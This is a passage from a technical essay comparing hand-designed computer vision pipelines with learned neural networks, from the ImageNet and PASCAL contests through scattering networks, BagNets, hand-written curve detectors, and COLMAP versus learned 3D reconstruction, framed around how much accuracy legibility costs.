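The organizers changed some of the categories between the 2011 and 2012 contests, and the new ones were probably harder. This may explain why the best pipeline of 2012 did slightly worse than the winner of 2011, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that hand-engineered vision had stalled. The Xerox and INRIA team reported that better training had improved its results on practice photographs by about 2 percent, yet its error in the contest was higher than Xerox's the year before.

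The same team also entered a smaller system, which shows how much accuracy depended on very long encodings. The error was 33.4 percent with about 64,000 numbers per photograph and 27.1 percent with about a million. Nobody could have followed a decision based on even 64,000 numbers, so a pipeline that people could follow from start to finish would probably have trailed AlexNet by well over 17 points.

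### Finding objects on PASCAL VOC

Researchers at the 2012 ImageNet workshop argued about whether AlexNet's success would carry over to object detection, which requires finding every object and drawing a box around it. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) recount in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that progress on the PASCAL VOC detection test had been slow since 2010, with teams making small gains by combining variants of methods that already worked. On the 2010 test, the deformable part model had a mean average precision of 33.4 percent. The leading system, SegDPM, reached 40.4 percent by combining part models with a program that divides the image into regions and with information about the surrounding scene.

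Girshick's team built R-CNN, a detector that kept much of a pipeline's structure. A hand-designed procedure proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object. The program stretches or squeezes each region to a fixed size and runs it through a network with AlexNet's design, which turns it into 4,096 numbers. A linear classifier for each category scores these numbers, and non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. A last step adjusts the boxes' positions.

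R-CNN scored 53.7 percent, 13 points above SegDPM, the best pipeline, and 20 above the part model, the most readable of the three. On this test, people who used the part model instead of SegDPM gave up 7 points, and using SegDPM instead of R-CNN gave up another 13.

One of the older systems, from the University of Amsterdam, proposed regions the same way R-CNN did. It described them by counting visual words based on SIFT and color, and its classifier was more elaborate than R-CNN's. It scored 35.1 percent, while R-CNN scored 50.2 percent without its final box adjustment. Most of R-CNN's lead therefore came from its learned features.

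These features were also trained on more data. PASCAL VOC contains too few labeled objects to train a large network, so Girshick and colleagues first trained theirs on the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs (pretraining) and then continued on PASCAL. On the 2007 edition, the second stage raised the network's score by 8 points to 54.2 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for the part model. The network was well ahead even without that stage, but there is no score for a network trained on PASCAL alone.

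A newer contest gives some idea of what such a score might have looked like. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) covers the first year of a detection task with 200 categories. Regionlets, a system with hand-designed features, scored 19.6 percent. A New York University network pretrained on the classification photographs scored 19.4 percent, and the best network without outside data scored 11.5 percent.

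In 2014 the organizers supplied many more detection photographs, and the best entry without outside data, which used networks, scored 37.2 percent. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the 2013 winner, a mostly hand-engineered system from Amsterdam, rose only from 22.6 to 26.3 percent when its builders retrained it on the larger collection. Pretraining probably accounts for much of the early gap in detection, but by 2014 networks led by about 11 points without it.

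### The same training tricks for both

AlexNet's builders had also used training tricks that few people had tried on pipelines. The most important was data augmentation, making extra examples from each photograph by cropping and mirroring it. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) tested how much of the gap such tricks explained. Their Oxford group had entered a Fisher vector pipeline in 2012, so they had good reason to get the most out of both methods.

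Their main test, on the 2007 edition of PASCAL, was to decide which of its twenty categories appear in a photograph. They gave the same kind of linear classifier either a Fisher vector or the output of a network's second-to-last layer. For augmentation, they cut five overlapping pieces from each photograph and mirrored each one, making ten versions.

| System | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Fisher vector, the group's earlier settings | 61.7% |
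| Fisher vector, improved settings | 65.4% |
| Fisher vector, improved settings and augmentation | 68.0% |
| Network, no augmentation | 77.0% |
| Network with augmentation | 79.9% |
| Best network, with further training on PASCAL | 82.4% |

If the group had compared its old Fisher vector with the augmented network, the gap would have been 18 points. With the improved and augmented Fisher vector, the gap was 12 points, so about a third of the larger gap would have come from using an outdated pipeline. Augmentation improved both methods by about 3 points.

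Part of the remaining gap came from color, because SIFT uses only brightness. When Chatfield and colleagues retrained the network on gray images, it scored 77.0 percent with augmentation, still 9 points above the Fisher vector. Adding hand-designed color descriptors to the augmented Fisher vector did not improve its score, so those descriptors failed to capture the useful color information in the photographs.

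Joining the Fisher vector to the output of one of the better networks raised the score by less than a tenth of a point, so the network's output apparently already contained nearly all the information the Fisher vector captured about these photographs.

This comparison has the same weakness as R-CNN's. Every network was pretrained on ImageNet and the Fisher vectors were not, so the 12 points measure the combined effect of learned features and additional data. A network can use a million labeled photographs of other things to get better at recognizing PASCAL's sheep and sofas, but a Fisher vector has no obvious way to do so. This advantage should count in full when estimating how much accuracy a ban on learned features would have sacrificed in 2014, but it should be subtracted when estimating how good the features would be with equal data. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, both sides had the same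 photographs, and the gap was still 9.8 points.

### Did the gap widen?

After 2012 most teams switched to networks. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, count 29 entries in 2012, 81 in 2013 and 172 in 2016. A few groups still entered pipelines in 2013, and the best of these, from the National University of Singapore, had an error of 22.4 percent. In 2014 nearly every team that described its method used networks. The Singapore group now used traditional features only to supplement its three networks, which according to ImageNet had an error of 10.3 percent alone and 9.8 percent with those features and a new way of combining the results.

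The winning error fell to 6.7 percent in 2014 and 3.57 percent in 2015. ImageNet lists it as 2.99 percent for 2016 and 2.25 percent for 2017, when the challenge ended.

Researchers now usually rank systems by how often their first guess is right. The best score in OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet* is 91.0 percent, which a model called CoCa reached in May 2022. CoCa still ranked first in Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026). These scores can't be compared with the pipelines' top-5 errors, which count a photograph as wrong only if the right label is missing from all five guesses. But Meta Pseudo Labels, a model with nearly the same first-guess accuracy as CoCa (90.2 percent), has a top-5 error of 1.2 percent.

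The table compares the best network with the best pipeline available in each year. From 2015 on, the best pipeline is still the Singapore one from 2013.

| Year | Pipeline error | Network error | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 26.17% | 16.42% | 9.75 points | 1.6 |
| 2013 | 22.39% | 11.74% | 10.65 points | 1.9 |
| 2015 | 22.39% (2013) | 3.57% | 18.82 points | 6.3 |
| 2017 | 22.39% (2013) | 2.25% | 20.14 points | 9.9 |
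| Latest | 22.39% (2013) | 1.2% | 21.2 points | about 19 |

Only the first two rows compare systems that people were actively improving. Between 2012 and 2013, on the same photographs and categories, the best pipeline's error fell by 14 percent in relative terms and the best network's by 28 percent. The gap between them grew by less than a percentage point, and the ratio of the pipeline's error to the network's rose from 1.6 to 1.9. If the pipelines had not improved, the ratio in 2013 would have been 2.2.

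If the pipelines' error rate had kept falling by 14 percent a year, it would have been about 16 percent in 2015 and about 12 percent in 2017. The gap in 2017 would have been about 10 points, the same as in 2012, but the ratio of the two error rates would have been a little over 5. On this assumption, the gap in points widened only because people abandoned pipelines, but the ratio would have more than tripled even if they hadn't.

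One year of progress is a weak basis for a forecast, and the pace might well have slowed. From 2010 to 2013 the best pipeline's error fell by only about 7 percent a year, though this figure is rough because the categories changed. At that pace the gap in 2017 would have been about 14 points and the ratio about 7. Networks were improving faster than pipelines ever had, so at either pace the ratio would have kept rising unless pipeline designers had found something new.

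No hand-engineered entry in the challenge ever matched AlexNet's 16.4 percent error rate, so the lag is now at least fourteen years, though hardly anyone was trying to close it for most of that time.

Before 2012, though, pipelines had received more of the effort. Their designers had spent years refining SIFT and its successors, while a single team entered a large network. The 2013 results suggest how much that network could still be improved. The winning company, Clarifai, trained a network of about AlexNet's size for ten days on one GPU and got an error of 12.5 percent. Averaging several networks lowered the error to 11.7 percent. If networks had received as much attention as pipelines before 2012, the gap that year might have been closer to 14 points than 10.

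### Computing power and faulty labels

The networks of 2012 and 2013 used more computing power in training than the pipelines did, though very little by current standards. More computing also made the pipelines more accurate, but the gains were small for the amount added. In Chatfield and colleagues' tests, going from 256 to 512 codewords added one point. The Xerox and INRIA team needed an encoding about sixteen times as long to cut its error by six points. Equal computing in training would probably have narrowed the 2012 gap somewhat but not closed it.

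Once trained, the network took 2.4 seconds per photograph to compute its features on one processor core with augmentation, while the best Fisher vector took about 120 seconds. If both systems had to run equally fast, the Fisher vector pipeline would need a shorter encoding, and the gap in accuracy would be larger.

Computing matters much more for the latest scores. CoCa has 2.1 billion weights, 35 times as many as AlexNet, and the leading models have trained on far more images than the challenge supplied. No pipeline has had comparable resources. The 2017 winner, which used only the supplied photographs, gives a ratio of about 10, so roughly half of the latest ratio of 19 comes from gains networks have made since, including the additional data.

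At such low error rates, faulty labels become a problem. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that the faults in ImageNet's labels are well documented. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs, they judged about five of the labels to be wrong, or 0.3 percent. A wrong label usually counts as a mistake for even the best system. Subtracting 0.3 percentage points from both error rates in each ratio leaves the 2012 ratio at 1.6 but raises the latest one from about 19 to about 25.

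Ambiguous photographs distort the ratio the other way. Some show more than five of the 1,000 categories, with little to indicate which one is the correct label. The 2014 winner, Google's GoogLeNet, made 24 of its mistakes in that sample on photographs with multiple objects. That is 1.6 percent of the sample, which is higher than the total error rate of today's best models. Those models have probably learned which object the labelers tended to pick, a skill with little use outside the test.

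The team also measured human error. One person, who had practiced on 500 photographs, got 5.1 percent of the sample wrong, against 6.8 percent for GoogLeNet. Another, who had practiced on only 100, got 12.0 percent of a smaller set wrong. More than a third of the first person's mistakes came from failing to tell apart similar kinds of animal, such as breeds of dog, compared with only 7 percent of GoogLeNet's. Some of the progress below 5 percent is therefore real but narrow, and the ratio gives it a great deal of weight. Halving the error from 2.4 to 1.2 percent doubles the ratio but changes the answer for only about one photograph in eighty.

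## What did learning add that human designers had not?

AlexNet differed from the pipelines it beat in several ways. It had more layers, and it learned its features as well as its classifier. We can't determine from the contest scores which difference mattered most, but researchers have since built systems that are partly designed and partly learned, and comparing them helps separate how much each difference contributed to the performance gap. The simplest hand-designed measurements, such as those of edges and stripes, turned out to be nearly as good as learned ones, but designers lacked a good way to combine them.

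### The same structure with different numbers

AlexNet is a convolutional network, so called because of the template matching in its layers (convolution). Some layers then summarize neighboring results, for example by keeping only the largest (pooling). A deformable part model does much the same when it matches its templates and keeps the best place for each part. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that any such model can be rewritten as a convolutional network that computes the same scores. The step that lets a part move at a cost becomes a kind of pooling:

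output(p) = max over q of [ match(q) − cost(p − q) ]

Ordinary pooling is the special case where the penalty is zero inside a small window and infinite outside it. Adding up the scores of the parts is one more convolution. So the part model lost for some reason other than having the wrong kind of structure.

The team then kept the part model and replaced its HOG features with the output of the fifth layer of a network like AlexNet, trained on ImageNet photographs. On the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, mean average precision rose from 33.7 to 44.4 percent. Adding parts to the root template had raised the score by 8.5 points with HOG, but raised it by only about 1 point with the learned features. Some of the learned features already responded to things like faces and cat heads, so they were probably detecting what the parts had been added to detect.

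The features may not account for all of the 11 points. Girshick and colleagues also changed the training procedure so that badly placed boxes around an object counted as mistakes. This change added about 6 points in their best version, which had no explicit parts and scored 45.2 percent. The HOG model was trained with the standard procedure. If the change would have helped it equally, the features account for only about 5 points.

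Lan, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Local Handcrafted Features Are Convolutional Neural Networks*, made a similar swap in a system that recognizes human actions in video. They pointed out that HOG, like a convolutional network, consists of convolution and pooling, but with templates that people chose. They replaced these with templates fitted to 200,000 short, unlabeled pieces of video and kept the Fisher vectors and linear classifier that followed. Accuracy rose from 42.0 to 52.4 percent on one collection of clips and from 72.4 to 80.0 percent on another.

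Most of this improvement came from templates that covered several frames. When the team learned templates for single frames and pooled the results over time, accuracy was 44.3 and 73.5 percent, only one or two points better than HOG. This kind of learning therefore improved little on human designs for describing a small patch of a still image.

### Wavelets that nobody trained

Scattering networks give a cleaner comparison because people specify all their features with a formula. They start from wavelets, small wave-shaped patterns whose values average zero. A wavelet responds strongly where the image has edges or stripes of a particular width and direction. If x is the image, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets, φ is a blur that averages over a region, and ⋆ stands for convolution, the network computes three kinds of number:

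- x ⋆ φ, the average brightness of the region;
- |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ, the average strength of one kind of stripe;
- ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ, which measures how that strength varies across the region.

The vertical bars stand for the modulus, which for ordinary numbers removes the minus sign. Suppose a wavelet gives 3, −3, 3, −3 as it moves across a striped shirt. These values average to zero, the same average a blank wall would give, but their sizes without the minus signs average 3. If the stripes came in bands, the sizes might be 6, 6, 0, 0, which also average 3. The second, wider wavelet can tell the two shirts apart because it responds to the change from 6 to 0 and gives zero when the sizes are all the same.

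With four widths and eight directions, this makes 1 + 32 + 384 = 417 numbers per region for each of the three color channels, or 1,251 per region. A photograph has 196 regions, so it is described by about 245,000 numbers, nearly as many as in the eight-region Fisher vector described earlier. Each number has an exact meaning that someone could derive from the formula. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012) says the first wavelet layer produces features much like SIFT's. The network matched or beat the best methods of the time on handwritten digits and textures, where images of the same kind differ mostly by small shifts and distortions.

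Photographs of objects are harder. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues, 2018) compared methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny color images in ten categories. Methods built on quite different ideas reached similar accuracy. Scattering with an extra step for rotation reached 82.3 percent, and a convolutional kernel network, which derives its features without labels from a formula for how similar two patches are, reached 82.2 percent. The best method in this group, scattering followed by a small trained classifier, reached 84.7 percent. It made about four times as many errors as the best network trained throughout, which reached 96.0 percent.

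Missing information doesn't explain this. With the same settings they used for recognition, Oyallon and colleagues could reconstruct good likenesses of photographs from the scattering numbers. The numbers contained most of what a person would need to name the object, but a simple classifier couldn't extract it.

### Adding learning a little at a time

The table shows the ImageNet results when researchers kept the wavelets and let training determine more of the rest of the network. The last three rows are networks without wavelets.

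| System | What training set | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering | linear classifier | 54.1% |
| Scattering | classifier with two hidden layers | 34.7% |
| Scattering, then three learned layers | those layers and the classifier | 20.4% |
| Scattering, then one learned dictionary | dictionary and the same two-hidden-layer classifier | 19.0% |
| Scattering with learned mixing at every scale | mixing and a linear classifier | 20.5% |
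| The same with learned noise removal | mixing, noise removal and a linear classifier | 10.7% |
| AlexNet | everything | 20–21% |
| ResNet-18 | everything | 10.9% |
| ResNet-152 | everything | 5.9% |

AlexNet's error is higher here than its 16.4 percent in the contest because these comparisons use one network and one crop of each photograph. The ResNets are later, deeper networks.

The scattering features in the first row performed very poorly. Fisher vectors with linear classifiers had half the error, about 26 percent, even though scattering features have a stronger mathematical foundation. Fisher vectors were much longer, and their codewords were fitted to photographs, though without labels.

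Oyallon and colleagues' three learned layers recombine the 1,251 numbers at each location, using the same weights everywhere and no input from neighboring locations. Only the final classifier combines information across locations. This design was enough to match AlexNet, so AlexNet's learned templates for edges and stripes gave it no advantage that fixed wavelets couldn't supply.

Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, wanted a learned step that they could state as a mathematical problem. Their dictionary D contains 2,048 patterns. For each region, the network takes a shortened list β of scattering numbers and looks for amounts α, none of them negative, that make this as small as possible:

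½‖Dα − β‖² + λ · (sum of the amounts)

The first term penalizes a poor match, and the second penalizes using many patterns. About 4 percent of the amounts were above zero, or roughly 80 patterns per region. The network discarded whatever the patterns couldn't reproduce, treating it as clutter. Training shaped the patterns so that what remained would be easy to classify, and removing this step lowered the score by almost 16 points.

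A variation on this experiment measured how much accuracy is lost by keeping to a calculation that people understand. When the team let training freely change a second matrix used in finding the amounts, the error fell from 19.0 to 16.3 percent, but the network no longer solved the stated problem and the mathematical account of it no longer applied. The understood version made about 1.2 times as many mistakes, a far smaller ratio than any between a pipeline and a network in the ImageNet contests. It is understood only in the sense that mathematicians know what problem it solves, which doesn't mean that anyone can say what the 2,048 patterns stand for.

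The most successful version put learning between the wavelet layers instead of after them. Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020), in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, kept the wavelets fixed and inserted a learned mixing step at every scale to select which combinations of measurements pass to the next set of wavelets. On ImageNet, this step alone cut the error from 54.1 to 20.5 percent. They then added a step that applies a learned change of coordinates and sets weak responses to zero, which cut the error to 10.7 percent, slightly better than ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the error fell from 27.7 to 12.8 and then 7.6 percent, against 8.8 percent for a comparable ResNet. Some of the ImageNet improvement may come from depth, because the final version used six scales and the plain scattering network used four.

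Earlier attempts that put all the learned layers on top of a finished scattering network had nearly twice the error. If a fixed rule decides what to keep at each scale, later learning apparently can't make up for it.

Fixed wavelets may still lower the best accuracy a network can reach. In Oyallon and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the best hybrid had an error rate of 6.9 percent, while the best ordinary network had 4.0 percent. On ImageNet, hybrids have matched small ResNets, which make about twice as many mistakes as ResNet-152 and about nine times as many as the best recent models.

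Hand-designed features also did better than they had in the contests when a stronger classifier followed them. In 2015, Florent Perronnin and Diane Larlus put several trained layers on top of Fisher vectors. Both scattering papers list the system's error as 21.6 percent, within two points of AlexNet's, though it still used SIFT features as its first stage. Such a system is no easier to follow than AlexNet, because the trained layers largely determine its decisions.

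### Evidence from small patches

The gap may also exist because networks use the whole scene, while pipelines tallied small pieces. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) tested this with networks that can only tally small pieces. These networks, called BagNets, are ResNets altered so that each feature depends on one small square of the photograph. A linear classifier turns each square's features into a score for every category, and the system averages the scores over all squares. People fixed the size of the squares and the averaging, and training set everything else.

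With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, the top-5 error was 19.5 percent, about the same as AlexNet's. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2 percent of the photograph's area, it was 12.4 percent. Earlier systems that counted local features had errors of about 25 percent, and ResNet-152's error is 5.9 percent. By this rough estimate, two thirds of the improvement between those systems and ResNet-152 came from better descriptions of small patches, and at most a third required relating distant parts of the photograph.

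BagNet features are very different from the learned patch features that Lan and colleagues found barely beat HOG, so the two results need not conflict. Lan's team learned one shallow layer of templates without labels, while a BagNet runs each patch through dozens of layers, all trained to tell a thousand categories apart. A patch 33 pixels wide can contain a beak or an eye, and HOG's histogram of edge directions describes a beak poorly.

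A BagNet's decisions are as easy to trace as those of Parikh's block-counting system, and Brendel and Bethge used this to find out what their system relied on. It recognized the tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers often pose for photos holding their catch. It labeled a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the picture also showed sliced cucumber. This is the same kind of problem as the asthma one, but here people could find the unwanted patterns by looking at the highest-scoring squares. They still couldn't explain how the network got from the pixels of a square to its score.

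Brendel and Bethge suggest that ordinary networks work in much the same way, and that their advantage over older systems came mostly from "better fine-tuning" rather than a different strategy. They have good evidence for VGG-16, a 2014 network. When they scrambled photographs in a way that kept textures but not overall shapes, its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent, although people found the scrambled pictures very hard. The effect on VGG-16 of covering several separate parts of a picture was also about equal to the sum of the effects of covering each part alone. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from this pattern, so the explanation fits the earlier gains over older systems better than the later ones.

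### Curve detectors written by hand

If human designs lacked only good intermediate features, could people have written those too? One team tried this for curves. A series of articles in Distill, an online machine learning journal, reported curve-detecting neurons (single features inside a network) in every vision network examined in detail. For one of these articles, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the curve neurons in InceptionV1, better known as GoogLeNet, get their results, and then built an artificial version from scratch.

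The design combines simple edge filters into short lines, then into longer lines and slight curves, and finally into curves. At each stage, a neuron adds up the responses of simpler neurons that lie along the shape it should detect. Rohin Shah reports in his newsletter that one of the researchers set the circuit's roughly 50,000 weights without looking at those of the original network. Setting so many was feasible because most of the neurons are rotated copies of one another, which reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about fifty.

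Cammarata and colleagues compared the handwritten and trained neurons on artificial images of curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of orientations and degrees of bend. But Shah notes that the handwritten neurons handled changes in color and texture less well. The test on artificial curves shows that the researchers had understood the main idea, but it doesn't show how accurate a classifier would be if handwritten neurons replaced its own. The trained neurons had evidently learned some handling of real photographs that the short explanation left out.

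The explanation also left out some curve detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) examined the same early layers with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to split a network's activity into separate features. This revealed more curve detectors, which filled gaps in the range of orientations that the known ones covered. Earlier researchers had missed them because they examined neurons one at a time, and a single neuron can take part in several unrelated features.

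Curves are also a feature people could have thought of on their own. Shah contrasts them with InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, which respond to places with fine detail on one side and little on the other. Nobody had proposed these detectors before researchers found them in the trained network. They are easy to describe and would probably have been easy to program, so designers had missed at least one simple, useful idea.

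### Could people have supplied the rest?

Designers could build deep networks without learning. The curve circuit has five layers, and a scattering network can have any number. But adding layers by formula soon stops helping, because each layer has to keep some combinations of measurements and drop others, and a formula that ignores the task is a poor way to select them. *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) reports that two fixed layers were about as accurate as the first two layers of a network trained on ImageNet, when both were tested on a different collection of photographs. The trained network's advantage came from its higher layers.

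Human designers could also produce large numbers of features. A designer who can define one wavelet can define a thousand by changing its width and direction, and pipelines in 2012 already used a million numbers per photograph.

The remaining contribution is tuning to data, and designers could do only the part of it that they could describe. They knew that objects shift, rotate and deform, so they built features that tolerate these changes. In *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014), adding wavelets that handle rotation improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.2 points. Learned mixing improved it by about 15 points in Zarka, Guth and Mallat's later experiments. The setups differ, but not enough to explain the gap. When Oyallon and colleagues examined the first of their three learned layers, they found that it also made the features less sensitive to rotation. They could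 describe this layer compactly, because after they rewrote its weights in terms of angles, setting 80 percent of them to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. They had no similarly compact description of the next two layers.

Much of what those layers have to handle isn't geometric. Two chairs can differ in almost every edge, while two breeds of dog may differ only in fur texture. Nobody has a formula for which differences matter across a thousand categories. The dictionary alone contains about half a million numbers, too many for people to set by trial and error.

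In principle, a designer could enter the right half a million numbers by hand, but in practice there is no realistic hope of finding them without an automatic search. A system can still be legible even if people needed a search to discover how it should work. The researchers learned the method behind the curve detectors from a trained network, for example, and could then write it down in a few sentences. How much capability must be lost for the sake of legibility depends on how much of the rest of what learning added has a similarly short description.

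Some evidence suggests that features can be much smaller than the networks that learn them. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* covers a study that began with a network of 60 million parameters, trained to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images. The researchers compressed it into models with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer, and comparable accuracy. They could then study how one of these models detects dots. But predicting a neuron's response is a much narrower task than naming objects in photographs, and even 12,000 parameters are a lot to read unless they follow a pattern like the rotated copies in the curve circuit.

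## Where did hand-designed vision keep up?

Hand-designed programs that work out the shape of a scene from photographs stayed competitive long after 2012. They use formulas that calculate exactly where a corner of a chair, for example, will appear in a picture, given the camera's position and direction, whereas nobody can write down what makes a picture show a chair. On clear, overlapping photographs, these programs were still more precise in 2026 than the networks researchers compared them with.

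In structure from motion, a program takes overlapping photographs of a place and works out each camera's pose (its position and orientation) and the 3D positions of the points in view. When a robot does this live as it moves, the task is called SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). Visual localization is the simpler task of finding the camera pose for one new photograph in a scene the program has already mapped.

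### Geometry that people can write down

COLMAP, the standard hand-designed program, starts by finding keypoints in each photograph and comparing their SIFT descriptors. This gives it pairs of keypoints that probably show the same physical point. Many pairs are wrong, since a building may have dozens of identical windows. To estimate how the camera moved between two photographs, the program picks a few pairs at random, calculates the movement that would explain them, and counts how many other pairs fit. It repeats this many times and keeps the movement that fits the most pairs, a procedure called RANSAC. It then triangulates, which means extending a line from each camera through the matched keypoint and placing the 3D point where the lines meet. Finally, bundle adjustment shifts all the cameras and points slightly to make this total as small as possible:

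total error = Σ ‖observed position − predicted position‖²

The sum includes each point once for every photograph that shows it. The predictions come from camera geometry. A point X meters to the right of the camera's line of sight and Z meters ahead appears f · X/Z pixels to the right of the picture's center, where f is the focal length in pixels.

Suppose f is 1,000 and a point is 10 meters ahead and 2 meters to the right. It appears 200 pixels from the center of the image. If the camera moves 1 meter to the right, that falls to 100 pixels, a shift of 100. A program can compute the distance from f, the camera's movement and the shift alone, as 1,000 × 1/100 = 10 meters. This works for any stationary point, whatever object it is on, and requires no training data.

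The formula also shows when the method will become unreliable. If the camera had moved only 1 centimeter, the point would have shifted by one pixel, and a matching error of half a pixel could put its estimated distance anywhere from 7 to 20 meters.

### Tuned SIFT against learned features

No formula determines which patches in two photographs show the same point, so we might expect learning to help most with matching. By 2017, several learned descriptors had outperformed SIFT in tests on isolated patches. In *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted and Learned Local Features*, Schönberger, Hardmeier and colleagues (2017) checked whether learned descriptors also produced better reconstructions. They ran three hand-designed descriptors and four learned ones through COLMAP on nine collections of photographs.

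DSP-SIFT, a hand-designed variant of SIFT that combines gradients from regions of several sizes, performed best overall. It placed the most photographs in four of the six large collections. For the Roman Forum it placed 1,583, compared with 1,407 for SIFT and 1,450 for the best learned descriptor. LIFT, another learned system, placed only 1,434 even though it had been trained on a reconstruction of the Roman Forum. But in the largest collection, from Cornell University, a learned descriptor placed 5,428 photographs and SIFT placed 4,999.

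RANSAC probably explains why better matching often made so little difference. A random set of seven pairs contains no wrong ones about once in 128 tries if half of all pairs are right, but only once in ten million if a tenth are. Better descriptors therefore help a lot when correct pairs are scarce. Once there are enough correct pairs for the program to find the right movement, it can use the geometry to reject most of the wrong ones anyway.

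*Image Matching Across Wide Baselines* (Jin, Mishkin and colleagues, 2020) compared dozens of methods on tourist photographs of landmarks, after tuning the settings for each. The score is the share of camera pairs whose relative pose is estimated to within a tolerance, averaged over tolerances up to 10 degrees. With 8,000 keypoints per photograph, a SIFT variant called RootSIFT scored 0.49 on pairs of photographs, and the best learned descriptor scored 0.56. On sets of up to 25 photographs, the scores were 0.68 and 0.71. Counting the shortfall from 1 as error, the error ratios are about 1.15 and 1.1, well below the 1.6 between the best hand-designed pipeline and AlexNet in 2012. In earlier tests on isolated patches, learned descriptors had done up to 39 times better than SIFT.

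The gap was larger with 2,000 keypoints, at 0.31 against 0.41 for two photographs and 0.50 against 0.63 for larger sets. Even the methods that won with 8,000 keypoints learned only the descriptor, and used SIFT's procedure to choose the keypoints and hand-written geometry to compute the poses.

Learned matching did improve. The method in *Co-Attention for Conditioned Image Matching* (2020) clearly beat SIFT on three large collections from Schönberger's benchmark, although two other learned methods did no better than SIFT there.

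### Networks that guess the camera's pose

Other researchers tried to replace the geometry as well. PoseNet, from 2015, takes a photograph of a known place and directly outputs the camera's pose. Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*, explained why such networks fell behind. In all of them, the last layer computes

pose = b + α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + αₙPₙ

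where training fixes b and the "base poses" P, and the photograph determines only the amounts α. If every training photograph comes from a camera moving along a straight line, the network can fit them all with base positions on that line. It will then place every new photograph on the line too.

Researchers trained two networks to estimate a camera's pose using pictures taken while riding up an escalator, then tested them on pictures taken while riding down in the next lane. Both networks placed the new pictures roughly on the upward path. Active Search, which matches hand-designed RootSIFT features and calculates the pose from the matches, estimated the new pictures' poses well.

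On computer-generated pictures of a shop front, more training data reduced the better network's median error from 107 centimeters with about 200 pictures to 33 centimeters with 9,412. Active Search had an error of 1 centimeter using only the original pictures. None of the pose-guessing networks consistently beat even a hand-designed program that finds the most similar known photograph and copies its pose.

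The pose-guessing networks seem to have done poorly because they had to learn the geometry, since learning other parts worked well. DSAC++ uses a network to predict which 3D point each image patch shows, then calculates the pose with ordinary geometry. On real photographs of the shop front, its median error was 6 centimeters, compared with 12 for Active Search and 52 for the best pose-guessing network. But methods like DSAC++ fail on larger scenes, according to *Reassessing the Limitations of CNN Methods for Camera Pose Regression* (2021).

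In *Out with the Old?*, Sattler had already recommended keeping the geometry and learning the features. He suspected that the link between a picture's appearance and the camera's pose was too complex to learn from the few hundred or few thousand examples usually available. It remained unclear whether millions of examples would be enough.

### Networks that output the whole scene

Newer networks, including the MASt3R family and VGGT, train on many different scenes and can then reconstruct scenes outside their training data. VGGT, from 2025, takes a set of photographs and outputs camera poses and 3D points in one pass, with no matching or bundle adjustment. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (Meza, Oswald and Sattler, 2026) compares such networks with COLMAP on 25 scenes whose true camera poses are known to the millimeter. The table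 gives the share of photographs that each system placed within each of two error tolerances.

| System | Within 1° and 5 cm | Within 5° and 10 cm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 10.8% | 44.3% | 2 s |
| MASt3R-SfM | 31.4% | 54.5% | 545 s |
| Depth Anything 3 | 47.2% | 78.4% | 2 s |
| VGGT-Ω | 55.5% | 84.6% | 2 s |
| COLMAP with learned features and matcher | 57.7% | 73.2% | 199 s |
| COLMAP | 77.4% | 83.1% | 88 s |

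At the strict tolerance, COLMAP failed on about half as many photographs as VGGT-Ω, the best network. VGGT-Ω did slightly better at the looser tolerance and was more than forty times as fast.

COLMAP did worse with learned features and a learned matcher than with its own version of SIFT, partly because its developers had thoroughly optimized that version. When Meza and colleagues ran a different version of SIFT through the same matching steps as the learned features, the best learned features produced better 3D models than that version of SIFT did.

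The networks are improving quickly. VGGT trailed COLMAP by 67 points at the strict tolerance, and its successor a year later trailed by 22. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VGGT-Ω*, trained the successor on more than 15 times as much labeled data. Error fell steadily as they scaled the network from 0.2 billion to 10 billion weights and the training set from about two thousand to two million sequences.

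Meza and colleagues chose scenes with good overlap and steady lighting, which suit COLMAP. In *ORBIT++*, Sabour, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 308 harder video clips, with crowds, water, darkness, snow or fast motion. They counted a clip as a failure if the estimated camera path was off by more than 40 centimeters in position or about 20 degrees in rotation.

| System | Type | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
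| MegaSaM | learned depth and motion estimates with bundle adjustment | 39% |
| COLMAP | hand-designed | 56% |
| VGGT-Long | network that processes the video in pieces | 95% |
| ORB-SLAM2 | hand-designed, for live use | 95% |

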